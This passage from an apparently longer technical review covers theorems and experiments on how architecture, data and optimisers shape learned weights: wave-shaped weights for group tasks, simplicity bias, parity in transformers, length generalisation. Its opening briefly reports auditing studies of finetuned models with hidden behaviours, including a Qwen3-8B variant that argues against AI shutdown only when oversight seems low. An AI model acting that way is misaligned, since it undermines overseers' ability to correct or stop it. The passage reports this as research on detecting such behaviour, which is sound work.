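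An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the target's activations helped with some models but were less effective overall. All 56 models share the same architecture, so knowing it could not have helped the agent distinguish the 14 behaviours.

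*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five misbehaving versions of Qwen3-8B with a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. One of the five argues against shutting down AI systems, but only when its instructions suggest little oversight.

### Can a designer limit a model's goals?

A designer can make some goals impossible to pursue by restricting what a model observes, remembers, calculates or affects. An agent that receives only greyscale images cannot choose a red object over an equally bright blue one of the same shape, whatever its weights. But this restriction rules out avoiding red objects as well as seeking them. And if red objects are usually in the top right corner, the agent can use location as a substitute for colour and learn to go there.

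A policy without memory has the same action probabilities whenever it receives the same observation, so it cannot reliably alternate between two actions if its observations don't change. Langosco and colleagues' agents were feedforward networks with no internal memory of earlier moves, but they could still keep moving to the right. A model can also use its surroundings as memory. A language model can read its own earlier text, and an agent with file access can leave itself notes.

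Limits on planning rule out goals that require more calculation than the network can do. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of successive steps in one pass, although it can do more by writing out intermediate steps. Goals such as going right or flattering the user take little planning, however. A model that can plan also may not use that ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found that most models did not fully use their abilities towards a given goal. For example, most could estimate a block's height fairly well as a separate task, but did much worse when the estimate was part of a larger task.

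The firmest limit on a model's goals is what the model can affect. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything its actions cannot influence. A program that controls only a thermostat cannot aim to empty a bank account, but it could aim to overheat a room just as easily as to keep it comfortable. The limit is much looser for a chatbot, because its answers can influence what its readers do.

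## Which theorems lead from algebraic structure to learned weights?

An architecture can limit what a model is able to do, but predicting what the model will actually do takes an argument that passes through training. A complete argument would have four links:

1. The design link leads from the architecture to the set of functions it can compute.
2. The training link leads from that set, the data and the optimiser to the weights that training reaches.
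3. The description link leads from the weights to an account of the network's parts that is unique up to stated differences, such as the order of the neurons.
4. The prediction link leads from this account to behaviour on new inputs.

All four links hold for the two-pixel layer with matrix rows (a, b) and (b, a) when we train it to send (10, 4) to (3, −3). Gradient descent with small steps reaches the only solution, a = 1/2 and b = −1/2, from any starting point. No other weights give the same function, and the trained layer sends a new image (200, 50) to (75, −75).

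Now suppose the only training example asks the layer to send (5, 5) to (0, 0), which requires only that a + b = 0. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts at every step, so a − b keeps its random starting value, which determines how the layer responds to contrast. Deep networks are usually more like this example, in that many settings of the weights fit the data, and the starting weights and the optimiser determine which one training reaches. The training link is therefore the hard one to prove, and most theorems that supply it cover only small networks.

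### Why an invariant function can force wave-shaped weights

Networks trained on modular addition often learn weights shaped like waves. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a network whose output is invariant to a group of transformations must have such weights.

The simplest case is a single unit that receives a signal x on a ring of n positions. It multiplies the value at each position by a weight, adds the results and outputs the squared magnitude of the total, |⟨w, x⟩|². The weights and signal values can be complex numbers, and at least one weight is nonzero. Suppose shifting the signal around the ring never changes the output.

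1. Shifting the signal one way has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If w′ is the shifted copy of the weights, then |⟨w′, x⟩|² = |⟨w, x⟩|² for every x.
2. Any signal that gives 0 with w therefore also gives 0 with w′. That is possible only if w′ is a multiple of w, so w′ = cw for some number c. In other words, w is an eigenvector of the shift.
3. Shifting does not change the overall size of the weights, so c has size 1. Each weight is c times its neighbour, and n steps lead back to the start, so cⁿ = 1.
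4. The only such numbers are c = e^(2πik/n) for whole numbers k. The weights are therefore w_j = w₀·e^(2πikj/n), a wave that completes k cycles round the ring.

With four positions and k = 1, the weights are 1, i, −1 and −i. For real signals, this is equivalent to squaring and adding the outputs of two ordinary neurons with weights (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The signal (5, 2, 0, 1) gives outputs of 5 and 1, so the total is 26. The shifted signal (1, 5, 2, 0) gives −1 and 5, so the total is again 26. With weights (1, 0, 0, 0), a single neuron's squared output would be 25 for the first signal and 1 for the second.

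That last unit has the same architecture, so the design does not guarantee invariance here. The theorem assumes that the function computed with these particular weights is invariant, whether by design or through training. It leads from the learned function to the weights, but it does not explain why training would find an invariant function.

The general theorem applies to any finite group and has several other premises:

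- The input is a signal with one value for each element of the group, or several such signals side by side.
- Transforming the input has the same effect as applying the inverse transformation to the weights.
- If two settings of the weights give the same function and each unit's weights have the same size in both, the settings differ only by a unitary matrix for each unit. For the unit above, this means multiplying all its weights by one complex number of size 1.
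- The weights are complex.
- If the group is not commutative, a unit can have a matrix of weights for each group element. Combinations of these matrices must produce every matrix of that size.

Each unit's weights are then an irreducible representation of the group, up to multiplication by a fixed matrix. If the weights as a whole are also orthogonal and suitably scaled, they make up the group's full Fourier transform.

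The weights then contain the group's multiplication table. In the example with four positions, the weights at positions 1 and 2 are i and −1, and their product, −i, is the weight at position 3 (1 + 2 = 3). Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues trained networks on pairs of signals related by an unknown transformation and recovered the correct tables for groups of six and eight elements. This usually still worked when they added moderate noise. However, their loss function rewarded invariance and orthogonal weights, so the experiment built in the theorem's main premises.

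For an ordinary deep network, the theorem covers only the first layer, whose weights must be complex-valued and orthogonal, and the later layers must meet further conditions. The theorem also predicts waves that extend over the whole input, but image networks typically learn wave patterns confined to a small patch, which the theory does not yet explain.

### Symmetric functions and symmetric layers

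In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem for ordinary real weights. They consider a network whose overall function is exactly equivariant, whether or not its architecture guarantees this. If we transform the input and undo the transformation on the output, the function stays the same. We can absorb both transformations into the first and last layers, which gives a second setting of the weights for the same function.

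The theorem assumes that the weights are identifiable, meaning that two settings that give the same function differ only by changes such as reordering the hidden neurons. Transforming the input must then be equivalent to reordering the neurons, or making some similar change, in each hidden layer, so every layer is equivariant.

For example, suppose an ordinary network on the two-pixel image computes

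v₁·tanh(p·x₁ + q·x₂) + v₂·tanh(r·x₁ + s·x₂)

and training has made its output exactly invariant to swapping the pixels. Assume that both neurons contribute and neither duplicates the other. A tanh network allows only reordering and sign flips, which leaves two possibilities. Either each neuron gives the two pixels equal weight, or the neurons mirror each other, with r = q, s = p and v₂ = v₁ (after a sign flip if necessary). In the mirrored case, the hidden layer's matrix has rows (p, q) and (q, p), which is the weight sharing that a designer would have built in.

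This result describes networks in the categorical language of parametric maps and reaches a conclusion about trained weights, but that conclusion depends on extra premises. The learned function has to be exactly equivariant, whereas most learned symmetries are approximate. The proof also needs a suitable identifiability result. Mathematicians have proved such results for tanh, sigmoid and some polynomial networks, but the question is still open for ReLU. The proof doesn't apply to some designs that already have symmetric layers, such as standard networks for unordered sets.

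### A built-in symmetry that changes which classifier wins

In one theorem, the algebra of the design itself influences training. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) covers networks with several equivariant layers, no nonlinear steps, and an unrestricted last layer that produces one number, whose sign is the predicted class. The network computes β·x for some vector β. Because the last layer is unrestricted, β can be any vector, so these networks can compute exactly the same functions as fully connected linear networks.

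The two designs nevertheless learn different classifiers. For a fully connected linear network, earlier work showed that gradient descent favours the shortest β that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the equivariant network instead favours a β with few or simple components in the group's Fourier basis. For two layers and a commutative group, this means minimising the sum of the sizes of β's Fourier coefficients. Adding layers strengthens the preference for sparse solutions, but training may then reach only a stationary point of the minimisation problem, not the best solution.

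In the two-pixel example, with brightness measured relative to mid-grey and a single training image (2, 1) in the positive class, the fully connected network learns a β proportional to (2, 1). For the equivariant network, the Fourier coefficients of β are proportional to β₁ + β₂ and β₁ − β₂. Because the training image has sum 3 and difference 1, using only the sum reaches the required score with the smallest total coefficient magnitude, so β becomes proportional to (1, 1). A new image (3, −4) then gets a positive score from the first network, since 2·3 − 4 = 2, and a negative score from the second, since 3 − 4 = −1. The networks disagree on this image even though each design can represent both classifiers.

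This is evidence that architecture can shape what a network learns without limiting which functions it can represent. But the networks are linear, have a single channel, and use filters that span the whole input.

Built-in symmetry can also prevent some information in the data from affecting the weights. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that if a network is exactly equivariant and its loss is invariant, the orientation of each training example has no effect on gradient descent. In the two-pixel layer, requiring (10, 4) to map to (3, −3) gives the same two equations as requiring (4, 10) to map to (−3, 3). An equivariant network trained only on upright molecules therefore learns the same weights as one trained on randomly rotated copies. The theorem holds for any set of molecules, so it doesn't determine what those weights will be.

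### The network with the largest margin

For group composition, even the architecture and a complete set of training examples leave the weights open. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, study a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For modular addition, its score for a candidate answer c is

Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² · wᵢ(c)

where u, v and w are each neuron's weights for the two inputs and the output. This network can simply memorise. Two neurons are enough to store the answer to one question, because

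¼[(A + B)² − (A − B)²] = AB

If A is 1 only for the right first number and B is 1 only for the right second number, the product AB is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With p = 59, storing the whole table this way takes 6,962 neurons. The weights have no preferred frequency, and the same method could store a table of random answers.

Morwani and colleagues show that the network looks very different if we ask for the largest margin. The margin is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, on the question where this lead is smallest. Doubling all the weights multiplies every score by eight, so the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. If there are at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 232 for p = 59, then every active neuron in a network with the largest possible margin has the form

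u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + φ)
v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + ψ)
w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ)

for a single frequency k. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also appears somewhere in the network.

A neuron contributes most to the lead, on average, when it uses only one frequency. Its average contribution is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the Fourier coefficients of u, v and w at that frequency. Suppose that u, v and w each have a total squared amplitude of 1. If all of it is at the same frequency, the product is at most 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If each splits it evenly between the same two frequencies, every amplitude is about 0.71, so each product is at most about 0.35 and the sum is at most about 0.71.

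An earlier theorem shows that when training adds a penalty on the size of the weights, the margin of the best possible solution approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero. It does not prove that gradient descent finds that solution. The argument also relies on an unusual penalty, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector instead of squaring it. In experiments with p = 71, networks trained with this penalty matched the predicted waves almost exactly. ReLU networks with the usual penalty came close, with about 90% of a typical neuron's power at one frequency.

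The prediction that every frequency appears holds for the plain one-hidden-layer networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, but not for their networks with trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues similarly predicts that every non-trivial representation appears for some other groups, including the permutations of five objects. But the ReLU networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on those permutations learned only some of these representations.

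### Following a neuron through training

Margin maximisation describes the best solution training could reach. Determining which solution it does reach requires tracking how the weights change during training. A study by He and colleagues did this for modular addition, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, from largely the same team, extends the analysis to every finite group.

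The network again has a single hidden layer that squares its inputs, and each neuron has an extra number that sets the size of its contribution. It trains on the full composition table, so it sees every pair of group elements with the correct product. Each neuron's three weight vectors start in independent random directions. In the first stage of training, only the directions change, while the sizes stay fixed at a small value. The sizes then grow with the directions held fixed.

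The argument for the first stage goes as follows:

1. While the scores are small, the network gives nearly equal probabilities to all answers. The loss is then approximately a constant minus the total lead of the correct answers over the average answer. This lead is a sum over neurons, so each neuron learns independently of the others.
2. Gradient descent makes each neuron climb a quantity that the paper calls its energy:

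   Ω = Σ_ρ d_ρ · tr(ξ̂(ρ)* θ̂₂(ρ) θ̂₁(ρ))

The sum is over the non-trivial irreducible representations ρ, and d_ρ is the dimension of ρ. The matrices θ̂₁, θ̂₂ and ξ̂ are the parts of the neuron's two input vectors and its output vector that belong to ρ. For modular addition, this is the same product of three Fourier coefficients that appeared in the margin argument. Training can stop only where the gradient of the energy is zero. Most such points are saddles, where the energy can still increase in some direction, and others are reachable only from exceptional starting weights. A random start has probability zero of leading to either. At the only remaining points, the neuron uses a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different), and its three matrices have rank one and are aligned.

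A rank-one matrix is a column times a row, so it involves only two directions. The weight for a group element g then measures how far g turns one fixed direction towards another. Alignment makes the three measurements share directions. The weight for the second element measures how far it turns direction A towards B, the weight for the first measures how far it turns B towards C, and the output weight measures how far a candidate answer turns A towards C.

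The neurons that Stander and colleagues found have this form, although their networks used ReLU. In the neuron that tests whether ab sends object 1 to place 5, A stands for object 1, B for the five values assigned to the places, and C for place 5.

### How the starting weights choose a representation

The theorem guarantees that each neuron ends up with one representation, but not which one. In modular addition, a small head start can be enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues derive approximate equations for early training in which the three amplitudes at each frequency reinforce one another. If all three equal α and their phases are aligned, then in suitable units

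dα/dt = α² − λα

where λ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, an amplitude that starts at 0.5 reaches 10 at time 1.9, while one that starts at 0.4 reaches only about 1.7. An initial lead of 25% has become a factor of six. With λ = 0.45, the larger amplitude still grows but the smaller one shrinks to zero.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also varied the weight decay while training networks on 80% of the addition table, with random answers for a tenth of the training questions:

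| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | memorised the training questions, including the wrong answers, and failed on new ones |
| 0.0001 | memorised the wrong answers but also answered almost all new questions correctly |
| 0.0005 | answered new questions well and ignored the wrong answers |
| 0.001 | did not converge |

The architecture and the kind of data were the same throughout, so an optimiser setting determined whether a network generalised.

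For commutative groups without self-conjugate representations (in effect, those with an odd number of elements), He, Wang and colleagues prove that when the phases start aligned and the input and output amplitudes match, the representation with the largest initial amplitude comes to dominate. The outcome is harder to predict for other groups. In experiments with permutations of four objects, neurons learned three-dimensional representations more often than one-dimensional ones, even though a one-dimensional representation can reach a higher energy. Each neuron tends to move toward a nearby energy maximum, even if a higher one exists elsewhere, and random starting weights usually contain much more of a three-dimensional representation because it occupies 9 of the 24 dimensions of a weight vector, while a one-dimensional representation occupies 1.

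In the second stage, increasing the sizes drives the loss to zero, provided the correct answer already has the highest score for every pair. The paper proves this condition only for the commutative groups just mentioned. A trained network reached perfect accuracy for a non-commutative group of 21 elements, but there is no general proof.

The first stage also has a gap, because the convergence theorem describes the simplified loss after unlimited time. He, Wang and colleagues prove that the real loss gives nearly the same path only for a limited time, which is longer when the scores start smaller. Training also includes every pair, so there are no new inputs to predict. The paper leaves generalisation from part of the table, and hence grokking, as an open problem.

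### Longer products, and solutions that training might not find

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the task from two group elements to a sequence of k. They encode each element as a rearranged copy of one fixed vector x and train a network with one hidden layer from weights close to zero. The network learns one representation at a time, choosing the one with the largest value of

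‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C·n)^((k−1)/2)

Here ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the strength of the representation ρ in the encoding, n is the dimension of ρ, and C is 1 if ρ is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. With two elements, doubling a representation's strength makes its value eight times as large. If all the strengths are equal and C = 1, the value of a one-dimensional representation is 1.7 times that of a three-dimensional one for two elements and 9 times for five.

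This bias towards low dimensions need not conflict with the experiments on four objects, because it concerns which representation the network learns first, while the experiments concern how many neurons end up with each. The training also differs. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues use squared error and let the weights grow from near zero, while He, Wang and colleagues use cross-entropy and fix the length of each weight vector. Knowing the group and the architecture is not enough to predict either outcome. The sequential theorem also assumes that neurons already aligned with a representation remain aligned with it while they reduce the loss. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues observed this in experiments but did not prove it.

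With one hidden layer, the required width grows exponentially with sequence length. For addition modulo 11, the formula gives 30 neurons for two numbers and 28,160 for ten. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, networks generally needed about the predicted width to learn the task perfectly.

A recurrent network can avoid this growth by keeping a running product, as a fold does, so it needs the same number of neurons for any sequence length. A deep network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes about log₂ k layers. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues prove that both solutions exist by constructing their weights, but they do not prove that training finds them. They report partial evidence that it does for recurrent networks, whose trained weights mostly kept different representations separate, as in the constructed solution.

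### How far are these theorems from real models?

The theorems draw their premises from different places:

| Result | From the architecture | From the data | From the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues | suitable units with complex weights | nothing directly, but the learned function must be invariant | nothing |
| Shahverdi and colleagues | identifiable weights | nothing directly, but the learned function must be equivariant | nothing |
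| Lawrence and colleagues | the group, the depth and the lack of nonlinear steps | examples that a linear classifier can separate | the preference for sparse Fourier coefficients |
| Morwani and colleagues | one wide hidden layer that squares its inputs | the group, through its full table | the largest margin, which training is assumed to reach |
| He, Wang and colleagues | one hidden layer that squares its inputs | the group, through its full table | gradient flow, two-stage training and random starting weights |
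| Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues | one hidden layer with a polynomial of degree k | the group, through all sequences, and the encoding | gradient flow from weights near zero |

In the last three rows, the network's design contains no information about how the group's elements combine. The same network would learn a different group's representations if it were trained on that group's table. These theorems are about the algebra of the task, and knowing only the algebra of the architecture is not enough to apply them.

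Some of the simplifications seem harmless. Single-frequency neurons also appear in networks with ReLU and other common activation functions, so squaring probably just makes the proofs easier. Training on the full table may not matter much early in training either. Wang, Yao and colleagues show that leaving out some questions and corrupting some answers weakens the main force on the weights and adds random errors that average to zero. Their approximation does not extend to the later stages of training, when a network that has memorised its examples may begin to generalise.

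A more serious limitation is that the group-composition theorems all assume training data consisting of one exact group operation, and no such operation underlies ordinary text. Even on cyclic problems, a model trained on text can learn a different method, such as the two-step, base-10 one that Llama-3.1-8B learned. A theorem about a network trained only on modular addition cannot be used to predict this.

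## Can an architecture predict which functions training will favour?

A design can influence what a network learns without making any function impossible to learn. The tree networks that McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested could learn either of two rules for forming questions, but they nearly always learned the hierarchical one when given correct parse trees. Some equivariant networks also improved faster with scale than an unconstrained one. If designs generally favour some functions over others, and researchers can predict which ones, they can learn much more about a trained network from its architecture than from a list of the functions it can compute. This is the best argument against the view that algebraic descriptions reveal little about what networks learn.

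### Drawing the weights at random

The parameter-function map sends each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings can produce the same function. If we pick the weights at random instead of training the network, the more settings produce a function, the more likely we are to get it.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, study a single neuron with no threshold. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. If both weights come independently from the same symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve around zero, the probabilities are:

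| Weights | Function | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| both negative | always 0 | 1/4 |
| both positive | x₁ or x₂ | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and smaller in size | x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and smaller in size | x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

If we now add one training example, in which the input (1, 0) must give 1, three functions fit: "x₁ or x₂", "x₁" and "x₁ and not x₂". Random weights that fit the example compute "x₁ or x₂" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. They therefore output 1 for the new input (1, 1) with probability 3/4, a bias that arises without any optimiser.

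In larger networks, random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random weights for a network with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. This network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. By extrapolating from their samples, they estimated that the probabilities of individual functions span 39 orders of magnitude. The likely functions were simple, meaning that their output tables compress well. Real-world functions also tend to be simple, so Valle Pérez and colleagues see this bias as the main reason that networks generalise. Their network generalised badly when the target function was complex.

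The bias towards simple functions depends on details of the design. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces it to common components such as ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation, and constructs architectures that lack it. The bias also depends on the size of the random weights, which is not part of the design. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), deep tanh networks became much less biased when these weights were large.

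Even rewriting the weights in terms of other parameters can change how likely a function is. Take the single neuron again and set w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁ + u₂. Each pair of w's corresponds to exactly one pair of u's, so this is an invertible reparametrisation and the two versions are equivalent in Para. But if u₁ and u₂ are drawn independently from a bell curve, the probability of "x₁ or x₂" rises from 1/4 to 3/8. These probabilities require a distribution on P, which is just a set in the simplest version of Para.

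### How much does the optimiser add?

Researchers can estimate the optimiser's contribution by comparing trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. According to the volume hypothesis, the fitting weights that generalise well occupy much more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, so almost any method of fitting the data would lead to good generalisation. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) supports this hypothesis. It estimates how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, arrives at each function, and finds that these frequencies correlate closely with the probabilities of getting the same functions by randomly sampling weights that fit the data.

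Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a large gap in accuracy between networks trained by SGD and random networks. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks by each method, using 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. The random networks averaged 82.8% on new images. SGD reached 96.3% from standard starting weights but only 83.6% from the large ones used in an earlier study, which had made the two methods look equivalent. Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy and left that of the random networks mostly unchanged. Making them deeper reduced accuracy for both, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

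The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Nobody can guess weights that fit hundreds of images, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to estimate how well typical fitting weights generalise. Their networks allowed only two values for each weight. These are the results for one of them on handwritten digits:

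| Training images | Typical fitting weights | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank in most of their other comparisons, though not at every step. At 600 images it was still considerable.

The theorems give mixed results too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices must reproduce an unknown matrix from a few measurements. It proves that with linear, tanh and similar activations, weights chosen at random from those that fit the measurements generalise worse as the layers get wider, until they do no better than chance. With linear activations and suitably normalised weights, generalisation becomes perfect as the network gets deeper.

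For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a more encouraging result in *Deep lifts*. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and we choose weights for a large network of width W and depth D at random from those that fit n examples. The large network's error rate is then at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because the small network can be embedded in the large one in very many ways, so the weights that reproduce its function occupy a large volume of weight space. If w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, compared with about nine million weights in the large network, though the bound still grows with W.

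So architecture accounts for part of the preference, and how large a part varies with width, depth and the amount of data.

### Very wide networks whose weights barely move

In one regime, theorists can calculate the preference before training starts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review work on networks so wide that each weight hardly changes during training. The output is then nearly linear in the changes to the weights, and a training step on an example x alters the output at another input x′ in proportion to

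K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the starting weights. This function K is the neural tangent kernel. For squared error, the kernel and the data determine the final function, and researchers have used this to predict test performance accurately.

But the network's hidden features don't change in this regime, so the theory cannot explain which features an ordinary network learns. Rescaling the output can also take the same architecture out of the regime. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a network with three. With an output multiplier of 30, the loss fell while the weights barely moved, but with a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons.

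### Why parity is hard for transformers

Fixed-precision transformers cannot compute parity (whether a bit string has an odd number of ones) for strings of every length in one pass, but higher precision and layer normalisation make it possible. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that computes parity but found that they could not reach such a solution by training in practice, whereas recurrent networks learn parity easily.

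Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty through average sensitivity. This is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's answer, averaged over all input strings. For the majority of three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and two flips change it for each of the other six strings. The average is 12/8 = 1.5.

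| Function | Sensitivity for 3 bits | Sensitivity for n bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | n |
| Majority | 1.5 | roughly proportional to √n |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

Attention averages over positions, so changing one bit in a string of length n usually has an effect of only order 1/n. For parity, that small effect has to reverse the answer. Layer normalisation can amplify it by dividing by the spread of the activations, which can be tiny, but this also amplifies any small error in the weights.

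Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about the loss. The theorem bounds the average squared change in an output that should be 1 or −1 when all the weights shift by a tiny random amount. However small the shift, on long enough inputs this change is at least about the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length n. For parity the bound is 1, which equals the squared error of always answering 0. For majority and the first bit, it approaches zero as n grows. Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute something else. A network that has learned parity on short strings would need its weights to be exactly at such a point to work on longer ones.

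Hahn and Rofin's experiments were consistent with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and for parity the loss around the solution became steadily sharper as length increased. The sharpness was orders of magnitude lower for the other functions and hardly rose. When they trained transformers on part of the table of a random 10-bit function, the networks generalised to a less sensitive function than the original.

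Writing out intermediate results removes the problem. If the network records the parity so far after each bit, the next step depends on only two values, however long the string is. When it did this, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

This theorem shows, without assuming anything about the training data, that the transformer's design favours some of the functions it permits over others. However, the theorem applies only to very long inputs and to transformers that read the whole string at once, whereas most language models read from left to right. It also describes the shape of the loss but does not prove where gradient descent goes.

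### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

A related theory predicts when a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that this happens when the task can be solved by a simple program in RASP-L, a small programming language modelled on what transformers can do.

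They prove a version of it for an idealised kind of training. For each n, this training selects a transformer that handles inputs up to length n, gives the right answer on all inputs up to length n/2, and is nearly as simple as possible. Simplicity covers the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention based on position alone. For large n, the selected transformers are guaranteed to be right on all inputs up to length n, while staying within a fixed limit on complexity, if and only if a single idealised transformer can compute the task at every length. The idealised transformer may use position only in periodic or local ways. The limit on complexity leaves finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one eventually makes a mistake on the training inputs as they get longer.

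To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language whose programs count positions and compare the counts. A simple C-RASP program computes majority by checking whether a string has more ones than zeros. C-RASP has no operation for checking whether a count is odd, and no C-RASP program computes parity. In practice, transformers generalise well to longer strings on majority but badly on parity.

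To copy D B A C, a network that has just written B can look for B in the original and write the next letter, A. In B A B C, B is followed by A in one place and C in another, so the same search doesn't settle which letter to write. Transformers trained to copy short strings often fail on longer ones that contain such repetitions. Across the algorithmic tasks and formal languages that Huang and colleagues tested, C-RASP predicted success and failure better than the circuit class AC⁰ did.

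*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses C-RASP, extended with operations on positions, to study retrieval and copying. It proves that finding the symbol to the left of a given one and finding the symbol to its right are equally expressible. If a language model is better at one than the other, the cause is probably something this theory doesn't cover, perhaps the text the model learned from. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, which gives similar guarantees when the vocabulary grows with the inputs.

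All these guarantees cover the training link of the four-link chain by assuming a learner that searches for simple transformers, which gradient descent is not explicitly set up to do. Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights have a similar effect on position-based attention, but their argument is not a proof.

### Do different architectures learn the same thing?

Different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar things, which suggests that architecture does not largely determine what networks learn. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Two designs, a convolutional U-Net and a transformer, produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise.

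*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) cites work by Kamb and Ganguli suggesting that two properties of the architecture, weight sharing and the small reach of convolutional filters, determine a model's ability to generate new pictures. This is one of the better cases for architectural explanations, but if a transformer without those constraints generates the same pictures, training on images can probably produce a similar preference for local patterns.

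The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever their architecture and even if some learn from text and others from images. *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites supporting work in which researchers translated between the internal vectors of different models without matched examples.

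*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the evidence for convergence by identifying two ways in which larger models can look more alike than they are. Wider representations can score higher on similarity by chance. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and studies often report the best match. Doubling the depth of two 12-layer models raises the number of layer pairs from 144 to 576. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to estimate chance scores and corrected for them, the convergence of overall geometry largely disappeared. Models still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, though *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the distances between those neighbours did not match in the same way.

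In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that this correction, when applied to the best match over many layers, can remove a real global signal, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Some similarity also comes from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that randomly initialised models resemble each other more than trained ones do. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. High similarity is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same procedure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to this inference on philosophical grounds, since models could be similar because they share spurious correlations.

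The agreement about neighbours suggests that data has a strong influence across designs, but it doesn't show that the networks use the same circuits. In the modular addition experiments, networks trained on the same task arranged their activations on a disc or a torus, depending on how the design combined the two numbers.

### Singular learning theory

The volume hypothesis concerns how much volume different solutions occupy in weight space. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, measures how quickly that volume shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. Roughly, a model is singular if different weights can give the same function. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes that this is true of virtually every neural architecture.

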